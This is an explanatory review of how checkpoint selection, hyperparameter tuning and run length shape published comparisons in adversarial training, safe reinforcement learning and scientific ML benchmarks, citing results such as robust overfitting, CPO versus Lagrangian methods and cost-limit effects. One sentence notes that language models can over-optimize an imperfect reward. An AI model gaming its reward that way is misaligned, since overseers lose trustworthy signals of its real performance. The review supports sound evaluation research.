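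The decline can be much more abrupt. Because a 10-step attack on every batch is slow, some developers use fast adversarial training, which attacks with a single step. It is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model still resists the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) follows one such collapse using checkpoints saved every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, robust accuracy under a 10-step attack dropped from 44 to 11 percent while ordinary accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent, so someone who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement.

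Checking robustness during training does not help if the check is too weak. During the same collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86 percent because the model had learned to give such short attacks no useful gradient. Longer attacks could still make it err. Even a 10-step check can fail, as in one of Pan's other runs, where robust accuracy stayed high on the validation images although the model had lost its robustness on the test images.

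A rule based on safety alone has a drawback too, because it can select a less accurate model. In the example from Yan and colleagues, the most robust checkpoint was almost 4 points less accurate on ordinary images than the last one. The choice of measure also matters in other fields. Language models can over-optimize an imperfect reward, and some cost measures in safe RL depend on the length of the run.

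### When more data removes the peak

Robust overfitting can make long adversarial training counterproductive, but later work showed that this depends on the amount of data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, using a generator trained only on that set. They counted 50,000 images as one epoch however many they had generated, so an epoch involved the same amount of training in every run and only the variety of the images differed.

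They trained each model for 400 epochs, chose the best epoch by robust accuracy on a validation set, and compared it with the last.

| Generated images | Best epoch of 400 | Drop in robust accuracy by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 9.1 points |
| 50,000 | 171 | 6.9 points |
| 100,000 | 274 | 5.4 points |
| 200,000 | 365 | 0.8 points |
| 500,000 | 395 | none |

As the supply of images grew, the peak moved toward the end of the run and the decline disappeared. This fits a common explanation that robust overfitting occurs because the original dataset is too small for a model to learn robustness that carries over to new images. However, Wang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause.

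With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came near the end of the run, whatever its length (epoch 370 of 400 and epoch 2,358 of 2,400). The best and last checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points. Longer runs also raised robust accuracy at the last epoch, from 63.8 percent after 400 epochs to 67.3 percent after 2,400. Early stopping therefore made almost no difference, and the risk was now that a baseline would be trained too briefly to reach its full accuracy.

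The stopping rule also affects how much the generated images appear to help. Without them, a 400-epoch run with the same batch size peaked at 54.6 percent robust accuracy and ended at 44.9 percent. Adding 20 million generated images therefore seems to raise robust accuracy by 19 points if we compare the last checkpoints, but by 9 if we compare the best checkpoint of each run. The other 10 points arise because the run without generated images went on too long, which its developers could have avoided by stopping early.

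Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, investigate whether very large sets of generated images resemble the benchmark's test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. If they do, some of the improvement in these results might not carry over to new photographs.

### Recent comparisons and leaderboards

Robust overfitting remains a problem for models that learn from limited data. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and describes early stopping as a partial remedy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that robust overfitting is less severe under weaker attacks, such as when the attacker may change each color value by only 2/255. Some researchers now use early stopping in their experiments. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks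 the validation images in every epoch and uses the result to decide when to stop training.

Other papers report results for both the best and the last checkpoint, so readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the stopping rule. Yan and colleagues did this when they compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer. The figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Best: SGD | Best: Muon | Last: SGD | Last: Muon |
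|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 45.8% | 43.9% | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Larger convolutional network | 44.1% | 46.7% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| Vision transformer | 31.0% | 30.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |

On the small network, SGD wins by about 2 points at the best checkpoint, and Muon wins by about 2 at the last. On the larger one, Muon wins by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 6.6 at the last. On the vision transformer, a different type of image model, the two nearly tie at the best checkpoint, and SGD clearly wins at the last. Reporting the last checkpoint therefore doesn't consistently favor either optimizer. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that using a small validation subset to select the best checkpoint may have introduced some bias.

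A method can also outperform its baselines only at the last checkpoint. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents BETA, a form of adversarial training that does not suffer from robust overfitting. BETA performs about as well as its baselines when a validation set determines the checkpoint, and significantly better at the end of training. That stability is useful to a developer who cannot run attacks on a validation set throughout training, but one who can will get a similarly robust model from the baselines.

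Public leaderboards leave most of these choices to the teams that enter. The best known, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), standardizes the test by applying AutoAttack to every model under defined limits on how much inputs can be altered. This makes the final measurements comparable, but each team still decides how long to train and which checkpoint to submit, so the scores also reflect those decisions.

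In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) argue that such leaderboards cannot show whether a gain comes from a better training algorithm, because the entries also differ in architecture, training length, settings and data. They reimplemented more than twenty methods, most of them forms of fast adversarial training. On each dataset, they trained every method for 100 epochs with the same architecture and no extra data. For each run, they reported the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images.

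The checkpoint rule strongly affects the results of some of these methods. When Pan reran the oldest single-step method under the benchmark's settings, its robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, so the last checkpoint would have had almost none. The benchmark lists the method at 37.3 percent on CIFAR-10 because the rule can select an earlier checkpoint.

Even under these controls, the conclusion depends on which version of the baseline a reader uses. Pan and Yao report that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass standard adversarial training with much less computation. In their CIFAR-10 results, standard adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 44.3 percent on its own and 50.5 percent with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the model's parameters. Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of the common setup for all methods. The best single-step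 method reached 50.1 percent, clearly above the plain baseline but slightly below the one with weight averaging, and it needed less than half the training time.

Methods that share a stopping rule can still be tuned unequally. Pan later used the benchmark to test a new method and took the baselines' scores from the published results without retraining them. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, the new method reached 27.2 percent, against 26.6 percent for the best earlier fast method. Pan had adjusted the strength of two penalties in the new method separately for each dataset. With one of them at its CIFAR-10 strength, the method reached only 11.2 percent on CIFAR-100. NuAT, an older method with the same kind of penalty, scored 14.4 percent in the published results, and a similar adjustment might have raised its score considerably.

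## How often published comparisons are unequal

No one appears to have counted how often papers on safe RL or language model alignment train or tune a new method and its baseline unequally. The reruns of adversarial training show that unequal comparisons occur and can change a result, but they are too few to give a rate. The closest counts come from other fields or measure something slightly different.

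The problem could affect most experimental papers. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning (RL), surveyed RL papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 144 papers that were not mainly theoretical, 131 compared the performance of two or more methods. The survey sorted papers by type of experiment, so it does not show how evenly they treated the methods.

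Three findings are easy to confuse: that a paper does not disclose how its authors tuned the baseline, that they tuned it less than their own method, and that the difference changed the result. An auditor can check disclosure just by reading the paper. Checking whether the tuning was equal requires tuning details for both methods, from the paper or its code. Finding out whether unequal tuning changed the result requires retraining the models.

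A high rate of nondisclosure is weak evidence of unequal tuning, because a team that doesn't report its baseline's settings may still have searched for them carefully. Even a team that tried twice as many configurations for its own method as for the baseline may have reached the right conclusion.

### Missing details about baselines

The clearest count of missing details comes from research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 41 articles, or 73 percent of its sample, discussed how the proposed model was tuned. For the baselines, 78 percent gave no information on tuning, 94 percent gave no search ranges, and no article reported the best settings found.

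If the 73 and 78 percent refer to the same set of articles, at least 51 percent (73 + 78 − 100) described tuning for the new model and none for its baselines. The review calls this surprising, because properly tuning a baseline requires choosing ranges and produces a best value. It also notes that tuning many baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks, which gives researchers a reason to skip it. Some researchers may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, though, and the count doesn't distinguish them from those who did no baseline tuning.

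Language model research has a similar audit, but it covers seeds. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examined the full text of 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and marked an item as unreported only after checking for it. It found evidence of repeated training runs in 10 of the 42 papers (24 percent), including 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and related topics. According to the audit, the difference between the two groups may reflect the cost of computing and the maturity of the tasks. The audit does not rank methods across papers because their starting models, data and training budgets differ too much.

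There is no count of how often comparisons in preference optimization are unequal, but *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that researchers who propose a new method may not fully optimize the baseline. It explains that reinforcement learning is very sensitive to hyperparameters and that trying many configurations is expensive.

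Small searches seem to be common in machine learning generally. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) cites earlier work which found that most experiments at top conferences used fewer than 50 trials, with hyperparameters picked by hand. Unequal effort matters more in such small searches, and the formula from Dodge and colleagues cannot correct for it when researchers pick configurations by hand. In the paper's simulations, only random sampling gave reliable estimates of a method's best and average performance on a limited budget.

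### Weak baselines and different run lengths

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles claiming that machine learning had outperformed a standard numerical method for solving the equations of fluid flow. Sixty of the articles (79 percent) had compared machine learning with a weak baseline.

This figure does not apply to safety research. The baselines were conventional numerical methods, which need no training, so their weakness did not come from a short training run or a poor hyperparameter search. The sample also contains only articles that claimed a win, and these probably have weak baselines more often than the field as a whole, because a weak baseline makes a win easier. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers underreport negative results, which would make wins overrepresented in published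 articles even if every baseline were strong.

The closest thing safety research has to a count of unequal comparisons is Pang and colleagues' survey of 21 adversarial training methods. It compared training lengths and other settings across papers, but did not record whether the baselines within each paper had the same settings as the proposed method.

Run lengths also vary widely across reinforcement learning papers. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) lists video game experiments that lasted from 100,000 to 50 million agent steps. It attributes these lengths mostly to computing costs and partly to arbitrary choice, and cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can depend heavily on run length. The variation makes a comparison unequal when a team copies a baseline's score from a paper with shorter runs instead of training every method itself for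 the same number of steps.

### How much tuning alone can explain

Even if most baselines were under-tuned, the effect on published results would depend on how much better those baselines could get. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Automating ML for Science*, where they had AI coding agents try to improve the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks.

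Zhong and colleagues also checked how the original researchers had set each model's hyperparameters. Ten of the 20 models had only fixed settings, seven had settings from an explicit search, and three were tuned on validation data. This does not mean that half of all comparisons are unequal, because a fixed setting can be a good one, and Zhong and colleagues classified one model per paper without checking how the paper had treated its competitors. They also selected benchmarks with public code and a model that could be trained in under six hours on one chip, so the sample leaves out large models.

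A test on six of the benchmarks measured how much tuning alone could achieve. In one condition, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 could change anything about the model. In the other, it had the same chips and 12 hours but could only search the existing hyperparameters. The table shows the improvement over the published model in each condition, with the figures for unrestricted changes averaged over four runs.

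| Benchmark | Original settings | Any change allowed | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Tuned on validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | Fixed | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter signals) | Fixed | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Search | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Search | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Search | 47.9% | 4.6% |

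Tuning alone achieved nearly half of the full improvement on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on the last three benchmarks. On ATAT, both improvements are too small for the ratio to mean much.

DART-Eval and TIDMAD are also the only two of the six whose original models had fixed settings. Tuning improved these two models by 2.7 and 3.5 percent, and the three that came from a search by 1.4 to 4.6 percent, so the absolute figures don't support the conclusion that untuned models gain more from tuning. Tuning accounts for a larger share of the improvement on DART-Eval and TIDMAD because the agent's other changes achieved less there.

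Under-tuning therefore could not explain the 46 percent improvement on Mars-Bench, where the agent replaced the part of the model that detects objects. But it could account for all of a new method's 3 percent improvement over one of these models. Tuning can also have a larger effect in safety research. The change in weight decay that Pang and colleagues tested raised robust accuracy by a relative 14 percent.

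Better ideas explain only part of the rest of the agents' improvement, because an unrestricted agent could also use more compute for training. On a benchmark for forecasting forest carbon, the agent reduced the error by 14.7 percent by combining 14 models, which took about 49 chip-hours to train, about eleven times the original's 4.5. In another run, with extra instructions on how to do research, it switched to a different type of model and reduced the error by 35.3 percent. That took under 6 chip-hours, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the extra compute.

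Stopping rules affected the starting models as well. The MassSpecGym benchmark tests whether a model can identify a molecule from its mass spectrum. The original researchers had kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came very early in training. When Zhong and colleagues instead kept the checkpoint with the most correct identifications on validation data, the model's test score rose from 14.6 to 16.1 percent. The best agent working without extra instructions later reached 18.4 percent. That is a 14 percent improvement over the rerun model, but it would have appeared to be 26 percent if compared with the published score.

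### Recent comparisons in safety research

Some papers search for good settings for every method they compare. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) does so for DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. For each, it presents the run with the largest gain in reward and also shows the other runs from the search, so readers can see how much the chosen run differs from the rest. It then repeats the methods with five seeds. Picking the best run of each method is fair if the searches are about equally thorough.

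Three recent papers on safe RL show how a comparison can be equal in one respect and unequal in another. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over when a robot starts to lose its balance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to cross a simulated city without hitting pedestrians or entering forbidden areas. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent rare but very unsafe episodes in navigation and movement tasks. The examples in the table are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common any of these practices are.

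| | Daneshmand and colleagues | Ascari and colleagues | Chemingui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 8 or 16 million, depending on the task, for every method | 500,000 for every method | 10 million for every method |
| Pretraining | 3 to 10 million steps for the recovery controller | Number of steps not stated | – |
| Search for the new method | One coefficient, from 0.001 to 1 | None reported | Core settings shared with baselines; three safe-cost profiles compared on one task |
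| Search for the baselines | None for the main results; later, three values each for two of the five | 6 settings for one, 16 for another, none reported for the other three | Core settings shared with the new method |
| Results taken from | Last 10% of training for reward, whole run for falls | Whole run | Last 20% of training for safety |
| Seeds | 10 | 10 | 6 |

In all three papers, every method gets the same number of steps in the main training run. The methods differ in their tuning and in what happened before that run.

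Chemingui and colleagues use the same network design and core hyperparameters for all methods, and argue that any difference in performance must come from the safety mechanisms. But the shared settings may suit some methods better than others. On one navigation task, SteinGate and the baseline EVO both kept about 99 percent of late episodes within the cost limit. In those episodes, SteinGate earned an average reward of 9.8 and EVO earned 3.7. A profile of acceptable costs sets how cautious SteinGate's agent should be, and the most cautious of the three profiles tested earned less reward. EVO might likewise have earned more with less cautious settings.

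Ascari and colleagues tried more settings for some baselines than for others. For the Lagrangian method, they tried 16 combinations of cost limit and step size on each of two maps, with three seeds per combination. For a baseline that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward after each violation, they tried six penalties with five seeds each. They report no search for their own method, although its learning rate and network size differ between the maps.

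The unequal searches probably matter little for the comparison with the Lagrangian method, whose violations on the smaller map ranged only from 77 to 95 across all 16 combinations. The new method had 99 percent fewer violations than the tuned Lagrangian agent when its safety estimates came from pretraining, and 80 percent fewer when it learned them during the run. The 80 percent figure is fairer because it involves no additional training, and that reduction is still far larger than the effect of tuning.

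On the larger map, the penalty baseline's agent never reached its destination with any of the six penalties tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. With no penalty, it reached the destination consistently but committed many violations. A penalty between 0 and 0.1 might have given a useful agent with fewer violations, but the search did not test any in that range.

Daneshmand and colleagues state that they did not tune the baselines for their main results, although they chose a coefficient for SafeExplorer from a sweep. To check whether this mattered, they later tried three values of one setting for each of two baselines that use the same recovery controller. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, tuning raised one baseline's reward from 1,500 to 3,544 and the other's from 3,415 to 4,427. SafeExplorer had earned 3,855, so they claim no lead in reward over the second baseline on this task.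 However, the robot still fell 738 times during training with that baseline, compared with 15 times with SafeExplorer. On Ant, a four-legged robot, neither baseline worked at any of the values tried. Tuning the baselines changed the gaps and removed one lead in reward, but no tuned baseline beat SafeExplorer on both reward and falls.

The sweep left out constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, the two baselines that treat falls as a cost to be limited. Daneshmand and colleagues ran both with a software library's default settings and a cost limit they chose. They argue that poor tuning does not explain why these methods exceeded the limit on the harder tasks, but searching over the methods' settings would test this more directly.

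Pretraining had a much larger effect than tuning. The main results leave out the robot's falls while the recovery controller is learning. The last row below adds those falls to a single SafeExplorer run. Go1 is a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot.

| Falls during training | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
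| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer with pretraining | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

Without pretraining, SafeExplorer has 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than standard PPO on the three tasks. Daneshmand and colleagues report that with pretraining, these ratios drop to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. On Ant, SafeExplorer and CPO have about the same number of falls without pretraining. With pretraining, SafeExplorer has 22 times as many as CPO, although it also earns more than twice the reward.

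The right count depends on whether the developer already has a recovery controller. A developer who has one can ignore the falls from training it, and the paper limits its main claims to that case. A developer who has to train one can divide those falls among the later runs that use it. If ten runs on Ant shared a controller, each would be assigned about 1,770 of its training falls. SafeExplorer's total would then be roughly 2,640 per run, which is lower than PPO-Lagrangian's but still three times CPO's.

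## Unequal budgets in safe reinforcement learning

A safe RL agent has to learn the task and its safety limit at the same time, and many methods enforce the limit only weakly at first. Training length therefore affects both how much reward the agent earns and how safe it appears.

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. At each step t, the robot earns a reward rₜ and incurs a cost cₜ, which is 1 if it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

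maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The sums run over one episode, E is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, which allowed the robot to do something unsafe in an average of 2.5 percent of its steps.

### How a Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty

A Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty on cost, weighted by λ. If λ is too small, the agent breaks the limit, and if it is too large, the agent becomes so cautious that it earns little. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the program alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and correcting λ. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual correction as

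λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the expected cost per episode and η is a step size. Suppose η is 0.01, the limit is 25 and λ starts at 0. At first the agent pursues only reward, and its cost reaches 75. The correction raises λ to 0.5. If the cost then drops to 45, λ still rises, to 0.7. If the cost drops to 15, the agent is more cautious than it needs to be, but λ falls only to 0.6.

An early checkpoint often breaks the limit because λ has not had time to grow. Later, the cost tends to swing around the limit, because λ reflects all the past excesses and is slow to come down. If the cost swings between 15 and 35 around a limit of 25, a researcher who can pick any checkpoint will find one under the limit, but a researcher who must report the last checkpoint may land on one above it. Spoor and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the last 5 percent of training.

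The settings of the correction rule determine how long the unsafe period lasts. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, explains that a low starting value for λ delays safe behavior, while a high one makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from learning the task. A large step size causes strong swings, and a small one slows learning. *Safety-Gymnasium* starts λ at 0.001, CRAX (Tomilin and colleagues) starts it at 0, and Spoor and colleagues start it at 1. Two papers can therefore use the same Lagrangian baseline for the same number of steps and get different amounts of unsafe behavior early in training.

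A common refinement, PID control, also responds to the size of the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of safe RL algorithms, compares the two rules on four tasks. The ordinary Lagrangian method produced large swings in cost, which the documentation attributes to the difficulty of choosing starting values and learning rates. PID control markedly reduced the extremes.

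Final scores do not show these differences. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four safe RL methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by more than 100 percent on average over the whole run.

### How run length changes the cost rate

Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average cost per episode during training was within the limit.

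Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 50 per episode for its first 2 million steps and 20 per episode from then on.

| | After 10 million steps | After 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from the first 2 million steps | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost from the remaining steps | 160,000 | 360,000 |
| Average cost per episode | 26 | 23 |
| Cost rate | 0.026 | 0.023 |

The agent fails at 10 million steps and passes at 20 million, although its behavior has not changed since step 2 million. After N million steps, its average cost per episode is 20 + 60/N, which falls to 25 at 12 million steps. A researcher could make the agent pass just by letting it run longer, even though the total number of unsafe steps would rise.

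Now suppose a baseline has a constant cost of 24 per episode. The new method has the lower cost rate if it trains for 20 million steps and the baseline for 10 million, but the baseline has the lower rate if both train for 10 million. Matching the run lengths removes the unfair advantage, but the result still depends on the length chosen, because the new method's cost rate falls below the baseline's at 15 million steps.

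Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run could "average away" unsafe behavior from early in training. They still prefer the cost rate to the total cost, because it is easier to interpret and allows informative comparisons between runs whose lengths differ moderately. To rank two agents that both satisfy the limit, they require the same number of interactions with the environment. One agent then ranks higher if it does better on reward or cost rate and at least as well on the other.

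Tomilin and colleagues count only the cost above the limit, average it over training, and divide by the limit. The agent in the example exceeds the limit by 25 for 2 million steps, so it scores 0.2 after 10 million steps and 0.1 after 20 million. Low-cost episodes therefore can't cancel out high-cost ones, but the score still improves as the run gets longer.

### Conflicting results for constrained policy optimization

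The Lagrangian method carries its penalty over from one update to the next. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced in 2017, instead calculates a new penalty at every update. It estimates how small policy changes would affect reward and cost, and uses these estimates to choose a change that should keep cost within the limit.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the Lagrangian penalty to the widely used algorithm PPO, on 18 Safety Gym tasks. They measured how far each agent's final cost exceeded the limit and divided this by the excess for ordinary PPO, which ignores the limit. The result was 0.593 for CPO and 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned 78 percent of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earned 24 percent, but they rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it.

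Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2017 paper on CPO, and suggest that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those in earlier tests, so errors in CPO's estimates matter more. Their version of CPO also left out the original's learned predictor of failures. The training budgets were equal on each task, but they tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the results might not show any of them at its best. They ran three seeds per task. Bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation, because Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

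The developers of FSRL, another library of safe RL algorithms, blame the Safety Gym code and its settings. They report that CPO achieves good safety performance in most tasks with their code and appropriate hyperparameters. They also warn that many papers reused the earlier code and may have reported failures for that reason. If so, some newer methods have beaten a weak version of CPO. The developers give no figures with this statement, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the improvement comes from the settings rather than the code.

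Ji and colleagues compare their own library, SafePO, with the Safety Gym code. The table gives the final cost on four navigation tasks as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 means the cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | CPO, Safety Gym code | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, Safety Gym code | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Car, goals | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
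| Point robot, buttons | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Point robot, goals | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

CPO's average excess over the limit is about 70 percent smaller in SafePO than with the Safety Gym code. On the last task, PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost with the Safety Gym code, but CPO has the lower cost and the higher reward in SafePO. However, part of CPO's improvement comes with a loss of reward. On the two button tasks, its reward falls from 34 to 8 percent and from 70 to 12 percent of ordinary PPO's reward.

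CPO still exceeds the limit on all four tasks in both libraries, and in a third library that Ji and colleagues tested. It does better on six tasks that limit a robot's speed, where SafePO's version stays within the limit on all six and the Safety Gym version on three. Ji and colleagues presented the comparison as evidence that their library was correct, so they had an interest in a good result for SafePO.

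*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. With a cost limit of 25, CPO's final costs on eight navigation tasks ranged from 29 to 49 and averaged 40. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 33 and exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks. CPO was still less safe than PPO-Lagrangian, but the gap was much smaller than in the Safety Gym results. The same group of researchers at Peking University developed both OmniSafe and SafePO, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

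These results show that a final cost measured with one library cannot be attributed to CPO alone. They do not show that poor tuning caused CPO's failure in 2019, because the later libraries changed the code and the settings together, and CPO still failed on navigation tasks. Confirming the 2017 claim would require rerunning the original comparison with both methods equally well tuned. A claim that a new method is safer than CPO therefore needs a comparison with a good current version of CPO, and preferably with a tuned Lagrangian method too.

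### How one shared setting reversed a ranking

The strongest evidence on tuning in safe RL comes from the hyperparameter sweeps that Tomilin and colleagues ran for CRAX in 2026. They took their default settings from a library, where other developers had tuned them for robots that move without safety limits. To see how much this mattered, they changed one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds per setting.

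In Point Push, an agent must push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. At the default settings, FOCOPS, a method that restricts how far each update can move the policy, earned a reward of 50.3 after 300 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian earned 25.3. Both stayed within the cost limit, so FOCOPS appeared twice as useful at the same level of safety.

Tomilin and colleagues then changed PPO's clip, a standard part of the algorithm that is unrelated to safety. The clip removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward to 81.2, while its cost barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.9.

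The cost stayed the same because the Lagrangian correction keeps pulling it toward the limit. If better settings help the agent learn, it can earn more reward at the same cost. The under-tuned baseline in this comparison therefore looked less useful than it was, but not less safe. A paper that reported only whether each method met the limit would have missed this effect.

The change also nearly eliminated the differences between three PPO-based methods with different ways of enforcing the limit.

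| Reward on Point Push | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO with PID control | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |

P3O gets about a third more reward than the ordinary Lagrangian penalty at the default setting, but only about 1 percent more at the lower clip, where P3O's cost of 25.9 is slightly over the limit. A reader who saw only the default results might attribute the larger gain to P3O's way of enforcing the limit.

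FOCOPS does not use a clip, so giving both methods the same clip would not make the comparison fair. Both methods do have an entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages an agent to vary its actions, but giving them the same value may not make the comparison fair either. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push from 25.3 to 70.1 but reduced FOCOPS's from 50.3 to 29.3. Which method earns more reward on this task therefore depends on the value chosen for both.

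FOCOPS also improved with tuning. In a separate sweep of 500 million steps, changing one of its own hyperparameters raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2. The tuned PPO-Lagrangian agent earned 10 points more than the tuned FOCOPS agent in a run of only 300 million steps. The published tables list 14 settings for each method across the two sweeps, counting the defaults once in each sweep, so the tuning budgets were about equal by that measure.

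However, three seeds are too few to establish a 10-point lead. With the same default settings and number of steps, FOCOPS earned 52.8 on Point Push in the three-seed sweep and 64.3 in the main evaluation, which used ten seeds. PPO-Lagrangian earned 32.1 in the sweep and 26.6 in the main evaluation. PPO-Lagrangian's 56-point gain from the lower clip is much larger than these differences, but its lead over the tuned FOCOPS is not much larger. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the first three runs on this task happened to agree more closely than later ones, so three seeds could give false confidence.

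The other two tasks do not show the same reversal. The next table compares the methods at their default settings and with whichever single change in the 300-million-step sweep performed best while keeping the cost under 25. Where no change helped, the table repeats the default result.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, default | FOCOPS, default | PPO-Lagrangian, best | FOCOPS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
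| Point Goal | 33.9 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 50.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 112.9 | 117.3 | 116.8 |

On Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm has to reach a target without touching hazards, FOCOPS earned three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian with default settings, but the two tied with tuning. On Point Goal, where the agent only has to travel to goals, the methods were close to begin with. Tuning removed most of FOCOPS's lead on all three tasks but put PPO-Lagrangian clearly ahead on only one. Because the sweeps varied one setting at a time, they may have missed better combinations for either method.

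The sweeps also allow a rough comparison of tuning with longer training. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's reward with default settings was 7 points higher in the 500-million-step sweep than in the shorter one, a difference that chance could explain. Changing the clip added 56 points with no extra steps. Someone who suspected undertraining and only ran PPO-Lagrangian for longer would have missed the main problem, which was the clip setting.

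### How the cost limit affects the ranking

Researchers also choose the cost limit, and their choice can change which method ranks first. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10. This showed how much reward an agent could earn at different levels of cost. On a task in which a robot moves in a circle, reward rose steeply with the permitted cost up to about 20 and then leveled off. Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 would therefore reduce the agent's reward much more than lowering it from 100 to 50.

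They then compared three ways of setting λ: the best fixed value, the ordinary correction rule and PID control. They tested each at two cost limits per task, using ten seeds for every setting, for a total of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. The table shows which approach earned the most reward while keeping its average cost within the limit. The limits were 10 and 25 for the first four tasks, and 25 and 400 for the others.

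| Task | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Fixed λ | PID |
| Point Goal | Ordinary rule | None met the limit |
| Point Button | Ordinary rule | PID |
| Point Push | Ordinary rule | PID |
| Hopper | Ordinary rule | PID |
| Walker | Ordinary rule | Ordinary rule |
| HalfCheetah | PID | Fixed λ |
| Ant | PID | Ordinary rule |

No approach was consistently the best, and on six of the eight tasks the winner changed with the limit. On the four navigation tasks, the ordinary rule won three times at a limit of 10, and PID control won three times at a limit of 25. A paper that used only the first limit would therefore favor a different method from a paper that used only the second, even if both gave every method the same number of steps and seeds.

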